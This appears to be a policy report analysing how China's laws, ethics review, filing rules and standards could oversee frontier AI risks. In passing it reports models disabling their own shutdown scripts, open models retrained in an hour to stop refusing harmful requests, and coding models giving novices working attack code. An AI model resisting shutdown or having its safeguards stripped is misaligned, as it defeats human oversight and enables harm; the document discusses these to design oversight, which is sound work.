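Statutes are the firmest legal basis available, and a revision in October 2025 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The revised law took effect in January 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Under the law's new Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight.

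The article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and it describes what the state will do. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new binding duties for developers and addresses no specific AI risk. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) was more positive, telling the national legal newspaper 法治日报 that the revision gave trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI a solid legal basis (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026).

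The two assessments are compatible. A ministry that wants to require tests for dangerous capabilities can now cite a statute that directs the state to strengthen risk assessment, but a developer that refuses to run such tests does not violate Article 20.

### Drafts of a national AI law

A national AI law could close most of these gaps at once. It could cover models that never reach the public, give one authority the power to stop a training run, and set penalties that ministries cannot create by notice. Four groups of scholars have drafted versions.

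The oldest comes from CASS. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) shows that the group behind version 1.0 was also researching the state of China's AI ethics review. The group's plans have since moved towards frontier safety. In early 2026 the CASS scholars outlined ten changes for version 4.0, including one on the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. Developers would have to monitor and assess these risks, and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. Another change would extend these duties to agents.

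Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024. They have since argued that AI risks are changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and called for technical safety standards, warning systems and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI reports a growing overlap between their group and the group at CASS.

A third group, at Nanjing University, released a much shorter draft in April 2026. Its 13 pages set out principles and leave the details to later rules. The draft treats activities that affect life and safety as high-risk, along with systems whose capacity for automated decision-making, social mobilisation or large-scale dissemination could trigger systemic risk. This category is broad enough to include many frontier models, but the later rules would determine whether a developer had to test for weapons knowledge. Zhejiang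 University scholars published a fourth proposal in October.

None of these drafts has any official status. The government's own plans have become steadily more definite during 2026 but still have no date. In a legislative plan published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, released the same day. It asked the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, and said that consideration of a draft would be arranged as circumstances allow.

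On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI law (钛媒体, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, 2026). On 3 November another of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, alongside legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to the news site Caixin (覃, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethics norms for the whole life cycle of AI.

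The phrase "whole life cycle" matters because it includes research and development, which most Chinese AI rules leave out. But the reported remarks contain no deadline and no mention of frontier models, and a life-cycle standard could become another content standard with a chapter on training data. The state planning agency's role also gives the law a strong economic sponsor. In July its spokesperson compared AI to a fast horse that should run steadily as well as quickly.

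Commentators disagree over whether China should have such a law yet. AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April called a unified law premature or inadvisable because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhi likewise prefers narrow rules first and a unified law later, once lawmakers better understand the technology, its uses and the existing regulation, but would raise filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank within three to five years. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University wanted the law to focus on who decides what and by which procedure.

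The argument about rigidity is persuasive for detailed tests, which may be out of date within a year, but much weaker for the allocation of powers. A law could specify which authority may halt a dangerous project, as Dai's approach would allow, and let that authority update the tests by notice.

In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, also called for specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight, and for a platform to supervise AI security and give early warning. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews as well. His inclusion of research is notable, but he was mainly worried about political stability, espionage and foreign cyberattacks. A law shaped by those worries might address misuse more than the risk of a Chinese developer losing control of its own model.

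Local legislatures are moving faster. By October, AI bills in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for the third reading of its bill. 瞭望 found that these bills combine model safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling. They generally base the level of supervision on how people use a system, with advance assessment for high-risk uses. This approach has the same weakness as the re-review list, because a general-purpose model may have no declared use. The draft in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, requires providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable, and includes a chapter promoting open-source AI.

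### The cyberspace regulator or the ethics committee

One argument for giving frontier oversight to the cyberspace regulator and the standards bodies is that they already do related work. The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting of the Framework, which names loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and it already screens models through its filing system. TC260 has experience turning broad goals into tests with pass marks. Companies also appoint their own ethics committees but cannot appoint the regulator that decides on their filings.

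These bodies can also act quickly. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity response team followed in mid-March. TC260 soon had a draft guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal. An ethics committee that follows up on a project once a year would have been too slow to help.

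Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add evaluations of catastrophic risk to the existing assessment and emergency rules, and to make frontier safety policies mandatory. This approach is attractive because companies already know the procedure. A developer that submits a thousand sampled answers could also submit the results of tests of the model's weapons-related capabilities.

The main objection is that the cyberspace regulator's strongest power, filing, applies only when a model is offered as a public service. A better test at filing would still miss models that a company keeps in-house or publishes without running a service. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre for this, with controls that tighten as a model's capability and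 reach increase.

The regulator's priorities are also a problem. Sheehan and Singer observed that concerns about political content have driven China's binding AI rules, and the standard's 31 categories reflect this. An office that must review large numbers of chatbots for content could easily treat a test for self-replication as a formality. The regulator could hire specialists, but the ethics system could do the same.

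Ethics review has an advantage in timing because it is the only one of these routes that requires a decision before a company trains a model, whatever the company plans to do with the model. Ethics guidance has also begun to include requirements about human control at the development stage. One example is the November guidance on robots that China Central Television reported, though it has no more force than a TC260 practice guide.

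Ethics review and technical standards could be combined. Article 4 of the 2026 AI Measures supports AI ethics standards, and the Measures do not stop a committee from asking for a test that TC260 wrote. WG9could produce the tests, CAICT or another institute could run them, and the ethics committee could refuse to let training or internal use go ahead without the results. Officials would still have to address the committee's lack of independence, since it would belong to the developer, and Article 26 could remove the outside experts who might correct for that.

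The table compares the routes as they stood in early December 2026. The entry for a national AI law describes what the proposals would allow.

| Route | Right projects | Right evidence | Power to stop work in time | Reviewers and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review: first review | Almost any frontier model developed in mainland China | Dangerous-capability tests only if the committee asks | Yes, before training; later steps depend on reports and follow-ups | Developer's own committee or a centre it commissions; weak penalties |
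| Ethics review: expert re-review | Listed projects, minus those that Article 26 excuses | Documents on request, but no right to test the model | Before training, and again after a major change | Outside experts with a probable veto; weak penalties |
| Generative AI filing | Public services that can influence opinion | Samples of training data and answers, with pass marks | Before public launch, but after training and internal use | Outside regulator that can block a launch |
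| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Agents, including their behaviour | Ability to detect and block bad behaviour, with no set test | No approval point | Guidance, probably without penalties of its own |
| TC260 standards for agents | Agents, as each standard defines them | Security tests still in preparation | None unless a regulator adopts the standard | Strong technical expertise; no sanctions of their own |
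| Emergency guidelines, 2025 | Generative AI services | Monitoring data and incident reports | Mostly after a warning or an incident | Provider's own response team; voluntary |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | AI in general | None specified | None | Full legal rank, but no duties for developers |
| National AI law | Potentially every frontier model | CASS outline would require assessment of extreme risks | Possible, if the law grants the power | Could create a regulator and real penalties; no date |

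## Changes that supporters and skeptics say would be needed

Publicly stated support for using ethics review against frontier risks is cautious. In 2023, Concordia AI saw promise in the system if officials enforced it strictly. It thought the detailed rules would help them do so and that the entry on highly autonomous decision systems could cover a broad range of AI. In its 2026 newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI was more reserved about the new AI rules. It expected their impact to depend on further details, many of which should come from the standards that CAICT and CESI are planning. Concordia AI did not ask officials to extend the review to frontier models in either year.

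Chinese officials and their advisers have praised the system in more general terms. Wei Yiming, the industry expert in Yao's article, called the 2026 AI Measures an important extension and improvement of China's institutions for science ethics, but was not discussing catastrophic risk. Supporters can also point out that the industry ministry's research institute counts loss of control as an ethics risk. However, the institute's plans for improvement are broad. They call for better laws, more participants, international cooperation, and coordination between ethics and industrial growth.

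### Chinese ethicists and lawyers

The Chinese ethicists who have written most directly about superintelligence want something quite different from the current review. 杨庆峰 and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. They write that the 2026 AI Measures have made it urgent to put an ethical response to superintelligence into practice, but their main chapters propose no amendment to the Measures.

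Under their plan, software inside the AI system compares how well the model and a reference model predict each new piece of input. When the accumulated gap passes a set limit, the software treats this as a sign that the model's ethical rules do not cover the situation. A logic module then isolates any contradictory commands, such as an order to break down a door to save someone and a ban on damaging property. The system pauses, a small language model describes the conflict in plain language, and a standing committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides how to resolve it. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule for the system. The team wants to catch at least 90% of such conflicts.

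A committee that could pause a system mid-task could act much faster than one that conducts a follow-up review once a year. But the plan relies on the system to pause when it should, and TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. Poor prediction is also a doubtful sign of danger, since a model trained on a lot of text about cyberattacks may predict events accurately while carrying one out.

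The Fudan team warns that tools for governing AI throughout its life cycle easily turn into "paper compliance" (纸面合规), a pile of assessments, audit records and checklists. It also adapts an ancient Chinese story about a physician who could cure a disease in the skin but not in the marrow. In the team's version, ethical guidance is enough for small risks, growing risks need compulsory measures, and the law must deal with the worst. By that reasoning, ethics review alone would be too weak for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

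赵, the Beihang law scholar who found that some reviews existed only on paper, would narrow the system by requiring review committees only in sensitive fields. Under 赵's proposal, authorities would consider a committee's conclusion together with a security risk assessment before deciding what to do. This would suit frontier models, because the assessment could supply the technical evidence that a committee lacks. 赵 also wants review to cover projects with significant and abnormal ethical risks, and projects run by technology companies powerful enough to act as gatekeepers. Many frontier developers' projects would fit one of these descriptions.

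杨进 and 杜严勇, two philosophers at Tongji University, are concerned about companies' motives. In *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*, they define "ethics washing" as conduct that combines a hypocritical motive with a false result. They trace it partly to the pursuit of profit and to producers knowing more than outsiders do. Their argument is conceptual and does not count cases, but a company that appoints its own committee and chooses its own tests has both a profit motive and more information than outsiders.

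Frontier AI oversight would need ethics committees that can stop projects as well as guide them, but even people who want stronger committees may not want them to stop projects. Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist in 张's conference report, described ethics as a "navigator" for technology and not a "brake".

### The proposal for frontier safety policies

The most detailed plan for regulating catastrophic AI risk in China, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves out ethics review. Its survey of China's existing rules covers generative AI filing, TC260's Framework, the emergency guidelines, the national standard for generative AI and the Cybersecurity Law. Its later chapters, on foreign rules, emergency response, earlier research and recommendations, do not mention ethics review either. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for the omission, though the 2023 Measures on ethics review had been in force for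 more than two years when the paper came out in June 2026.

Zhang and colleagues start their argument from China's disaster management system, which the Emergency Response Law divides into four phases: prevention, early detection, response and recovery. TC260's emergency guidelines apply the same phases to AI. Zhang and colleagues think frontier safety policies could supply what the first two phases lack, and they compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. They define an AI catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

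Their definition of a frontier safety policy includes plans for emergencies as well as tests, thresholds and safeguards. For example, a company might decide before training that it will restrict access and tighten security around the weights if its model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen.

The proposal would make such a policy a condition of generative AI filing. Providers already have to keep documents on their training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and they would add the policy to these. At a minimum, it would set several thresholds above the current model's abilities and specify the extra safeguards for each. The security assessment would also test for catastrophic risk. Regulators could, for instance, require developers to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results. They could let developers choose their own thresholds,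 as California does, or prescribe safeguards for each level of risk.

TC260 could also write a new standard for this. Zhang and colleagues point to a precedent from February 2024, when TC260 told providers in a technical document to watch for long-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Their other option is to put the duty into a future AI law.

They support compulsion because voluntary promises have a poor record. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI were among 20 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. When the authors wrote, eight of the 20 had broken that promise, including all three of these companies. Zhipu has since helped write the November 2026 framework for open-weight models. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and a similar New York law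 takes effect in January 2027.

The paper acknowledges that these policies work best for risks that people can foresee and measure. Their effect also depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and honest companies. Self-auditing can lead to underreporting, while government control can produce rigid requirements.

Filing also comes too late for the paper's aim of reducing catastrophic risk throughout research and development. An ethics committee could ask for the same policy before training begins.

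### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which appeared in November, also calls for capability tests. Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and staff of CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, so the report could influence that regulator. The report does not represent the position of any country or institution.

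The paper assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six areas and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, governing open-source AI, or reporting incidents and near misses. The paper warns against treating the results as a ranking, and because it relies on public information, it will miss tests that governments keep secret. Still, many countries seem to have found it easier to set up institutions than to check what models can do, and China's ethics review has the same problem.

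For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the writers call for dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. They also want people to remain able to take over a system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. These proposals are close to what Zhang and colleagues want, and their contributors include people from several leading Chinese developers.

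The report is less helpful on timing and priority. A test "before deployment" may come after a company has trained a model and used it internally. The report describes crime and other misuse, unreliable information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns at present. It says catastrophic risks deserve preparation, but that the conditions that could trigger them are still poorly understood.

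### Six possible changes

Named sources have proposed compulsory dangerous-capability evaluations, mandatory frontier safety policies and a legal power to halt dangerous AI, but none proposes making these part of ethics review. That idea and the other changes in the table come from the analysis in the preceding sections.

| Change | Who could adopt it | Instrument | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier entry on the re-review list | Industry and science ministries, with other departments | New version of the list under Article 21 | This analysis |
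| Compulsory dangerous-capability evaluations | The ten bodies behind the 2026 AI Measures | Amendment to Articles 12 and 15, supported by a standard | Zhang and colleagues, for filing; World Internet Conference, before deployment |
| Mandatory frontier safety policies | The same ten bodies, or the legislature | Amendment to Article 12, or an AI law | Zhang and colleagues, for filing, a standard or a law |
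| National expert panel | The same ten bodies | Amendment to Articles 22 and 23 | This analysis |
| Narrower Article 26 | Industry ministry, with other departments | Interpretation under Article 36, or an amendment | This analysis |
| Penalties and a basis in statute | The legislature or the State Council | AI law, amended science law or administrative regulation | A legal scholar, for the power to halt AI; this analysis, for the penalties |

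### A frontier entry on the re-review list

Adding an entry to the list would be the easiest of these changes. Under Article 21, the industry and science ministries "dynamically adjust" the list with other departments (Geopolitechs' translation), so they would not have to amend any of the articles. A convenient time to add the entry would be when the industry ministry updates the list using the pilot programme's findings, as it planned to do.

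The harder task is to define a frontier model. One option is to use the amount of computing power in training. An entry of this kind might read:

> Research and development of general-purpose AI models whose training uses, or is expected to use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total.

The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be on the list. The company has to plan and pay for this computing power in advance, so an official can check the estimate against its contracts and data centre records.

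But the biology model described earlier might have seven billion parameters and train on one trillion tokens. That would take about 4.2 × 10²² operations, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold, however much information about pathogens the model could provide. Efficient general-purpose models could also fall below it, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover that model, along with many harmless ones.

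The threshold is also hard to apply to retrained models. If the total includes the original developer's training, every small company that adapts a large open model will need expert re-review. If it doesn't, a company could download a listed model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests without coming near the threshold. Researchers have done this in one hour on a single processor.

The alternative is to define the entry by what a model can do:

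> Research and development of AI models and systems that, without their safeguards, can or may reasonably be expected to: give untrained people substantial help with biological or chemical weapons; carry out damaging cyberattacks or enable untrained people to do so; copy themselves, obtain resources or resist shutdown without permission; or conduct most stages of AI research without human direction.

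This draft follows the risks much more closely, and it would not go out of date as training became more efficient. The World Internet Conference writers also define frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, because the frontier moves. However, a model cannot be tested before it is trained, so the committee would have to rely on the developer's forecast, and an optimistic developer could keep its project off the list. The draft would also need a standard for what counts as "substantial" or "damaging".

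The table applies both drafts to the five test projects. It assumes that the general-purpose model uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and that the two agents are built on models the company already has.

| Project | Computing-power entry | Capability entry |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with no fixed use | Yes | Yes, if the forecast or later tests show a listed ability |
| Coding agent with network access | No, because the project trains no large model | Yes, if it can attack other systems or copy itself |
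| Model that could help with biological weapons | No | Yes, if the developer recognises the ability |
| Agent that does AI research in-house | No | Yes, if it can do most of the work alone |
| Automated power grid controller | No | No, but the existing autonomy entry covers it |

The ministries could combine the drafts and require expert re-review of any project that met either test. The computing-power test would cover the largest models before training, when capability forecasts are least reliable. The capability test would cover smaller models and agents, and any model whose results surprised its developer. The industry ministry could also interpret the autonomy entry to include agents on open networks. This would not require a new entry, but it would not cover the biology model.

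A skeptic could reply that listing a model achieves little by itself, because the provincial experts would still have no right to test it. This is largely correct. The experts could probably veto a project, but they would need better evidence to use that power well.

### Compulsory dangerous-capability evaluations

To get that evidence, the ten bodies could amend Article 12 to require test results as well as testing methods, and Article 15 to make reviewers consider the results. The details belong in a standard, which experts can update more often. Since the results do not exist before training, the committee would first approve only the training and would need to see the results before approving internal use or release.

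Chinese ethics bodies have already written technical tests into their guidance. *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026) describes the August guidance on AI in medical imaging, which says an algorithm should reach suitable levels of sensitivity (detecting disease when it is present) and specificity (not reporting disease when it is absent). Researchers should also check that its results hold up across equipment, hospitals and groups of patients. An ethics standard for frontier models could similarly include shutdown tests with several kinds of task and control software.

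CAICT has shown that such tests can produce specific results. In its November 2025 tests of 15 coding models, which Concordia AI summarised, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. A committee could act on figures like these much more easily than on a developer's assurance that its model is safe.

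The main danger is that compulsory tests will become easy. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that CAICT's own safety benchmark had narrowed. The first edition, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. CAICT added a frontier safety category in 2026, but the earlier narrowing shows why the Measures themselves should name the risks that every set of tests must cover and leave only the methods to the standard. An outside institute should run at least some of the tests.

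### Mandatory frontier safety policies

An amendment to Article 12 could require frontier developers to include capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one triggers, in their prevention and emergency plans. The committee would approve the plan before training and check at each follow-up whether the company had kept to it.

This would give the committee an agreed point at which work must stop, which it now lacks. In the hypothetical 2027 project, the leader had to decide whether the half-trained model's ability to exploit software flaws counted as a change in risk. With a policy in place, the company would have answered that question in January, before it had an expensive half-trained model to protect.

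But a company that writes its own thresholds can set them too high, or change them when they become inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues point to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. METR's policy director worried that moving away from clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to make the policies binding. Ethics review would help if the rules treated any loosening of a threshold as a major change, so that the company had to return to the committee and the outside experts before making it.

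Competition is harder to deal with, because a Chinese company bound by its policy might have to stop while an American competitor continued. No Chinese rule can solve that, though a rule binding every Chinese frontier developer would at least prevent the same problem among them.

### A national expert panel

One panel could review frontier models in place of the provincial expert groups. The ten bodies would need to amend Article 22 so that private companies apply to the same place as central enterprises, and Article 23 so that the panel can test models and approve projects with conditions. Its members would need to include specialists in pathogens, cyberattacks and model evaluation. The panel could compare DeepSeek's model with Moonshot's, and companies could no longer look for a lenient province.

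A weaker version would need no amendment. Article 23 lets provinces entrust re-review to a service centre, so Beijing, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Guangdong could all choose the same one. Each would keep its formal power and could withdraw.

China's national ethics experts write general guidance and do not decide whether a particular company may proceed. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's medical subcommittee wrote the imaging guidance, and its AI subcommittee wrote the guidance on robots. These groups show that the science ministry can assemble specialists from universities, hospitals and laboratories. The Fudan team's standing committee would make decisions about conflicts that an AI system had reported, but not about whether to train the system.

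A national panel may struggle to find enough independent members. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model work for developers or for the institutes that write the standards, and the World Internet Conference's contributors include both. The panel could become a small group of colleagues reviewing one another's work. However, the provinces face the same shortage, and each would have to find its own experts, while a national panel would need only one set. The national panel could also publish its members' interests, exclude anyone with a link to the developer under review, and draw on academics in biosecurity and computer security who do not build AI models.

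### A narrower Article 26

None of this would help much if most public chatbots could skip expert re-review because their developers file with the cyberspace regulator. The industry ministry could prevent that by interpreting Article 26 under Article 36 to mean that the exemption starts only after a company has completed its filing and covers only the risks the cyberspace regulator has examined. A chatbot that had passed the content assessment would then be exempt from a second review for discrimination, but not from review for weapons risks or loss of control. If the ministry thought this went beyond interpretation, the ten bodies could amend the article to exclude frontier models from the exemption.

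Companies would object that they had to undergo the same oversight twice, which Article 26 is meant to prevent. The cyberspace regulator might also see the change as criticism of its filing system. Both objections would weaken if the exemption were restored once filing included the tests that Zhang and colleagues propose. A company could then use the same results for both procedures, but it would still need a review before training, which filing cannot provide.

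### Penalties and a basis in statute

Only a higher-ranking law can provide serious penalties. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee could put them in an AI law or add them to the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The State Council could act sooner with an administrative regulation, which ranks below statutes but can create fines.

The boldest proposal comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the draft AI laws. Concordia AI reports that he wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He has in mind superintelligent systems that could threaten human survival, and he wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. It would cover models still in training and would not depend on a company's own committee.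 Because the State Council sits at the top of government, the power suits rare emergencies better than routine supervision of dozens of projects.

For routine cases, the law could set fines for developers that train a listed model without approval, hide failed tests or continue after a suspension. It could also let the supervising authority order an immediate stop. No named source has proposed these penalties for ethics review.

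赵 leaves open whether legal liability can fix reviews that exist only on paper. If officials punish companies for missing documents, companies will produce more documents. Penalties should therefore apply to acts an inspector can verify, such as starting a training run without permission. An inspector can't easily prove that a committee thought too little about an ethical question, and a law that tried to punish this would mostly lead committees to write longer minutes.

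Timing is also a problem, because the government has given no date for a comprehensive AI law and Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether one is needed. The ministries could change the list and the exemption first, since neither change needs new penalties to take effect.

### The skeptics' case

The first reason to doubt that these changes will happen is that Chinese AI policy prioritizes development. The industry ministry presents ethics governance as a way to secure the industry's "high-quality development." It took the same approach abroad in July, when it guided the release of an international action plan on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for governance throughout the AI life cycle and measures graded by risk. The technologies it promotes deal with explainability, privacy and bias.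 Xinhua's account does not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse, even though the plan came out at the conference where Xi said AI must remain under human control.

The state also has a stake in the outcome. Zhang and colleagues cite a law review article arguing that the Chinese government has conflicting roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI. A ministry in that position may be willing to delay a small company's chatbot but much less willing to delay a model it regards as a national achievement.

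China can prioritize AI development and still impose strict rules. It required companies to file their public chatbots with regulators in 2023, when its industry was trying to catch up with OpenAI. But content control was already a political priority then, and skeptics can reasonably question who in government would push as hard for testing whether models can self-replicate.

They can also cite CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control and self-awareness in advanced AI a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. If the ministry follows this advice, it has little reason to spend its experts' time on frontier models.

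That ranking is more than a year old, and the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have weakened its main premise. Even in 2025, CAICT wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking is also a weak argument against reviewing for cyber misuse, since CAICT rated nine of 15 coding models medium risk and two high risk.

Rivalry between ministries could block the changes even if officials agreed about the danger. A frontier entry on the list would give the industry and science ministries more power over models that companies already file with the cyberspace regulator. The regulator could reasonably prefer to add tests to its own system, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. No public document shows a dispute, so this argument is inferred from the ministries' interests. Article 21 requires the two lead ministries to work on the list with other departments,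 which gives the regulator a way to take part.

The most practical objection is that ethics committees lack the technical depth for this work. Their members may never have seen a dangerous-capability evaluation, and many companies have few results to show them. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. CAICT found that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. If a rule required frontier tests tomorrow, many committees would therefore not yet be able to judge the results.

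Supporters can answer that people will develop the expertise once it is needed. Chinese companies learned to sample thousands of chatbot answers when the filing process required it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT already have tests that others could use. The ministries could start with the few developers that train the largest models, since their staff are the most likely to understand the results, and send those cases to the national panel.

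Until then, a weak review could do harm. A company whose committee had approved a model without testing it for weapons knowledge could still tell customers, investors and officials that the model had passed ethics review. 杨进 and 杜严勇 describe this kind of false result, and it could make regulators less likely to examine the model again. The ministries could reduce the danger by requiring each approval to list the model version, the capabilities tested and the risks not examined.
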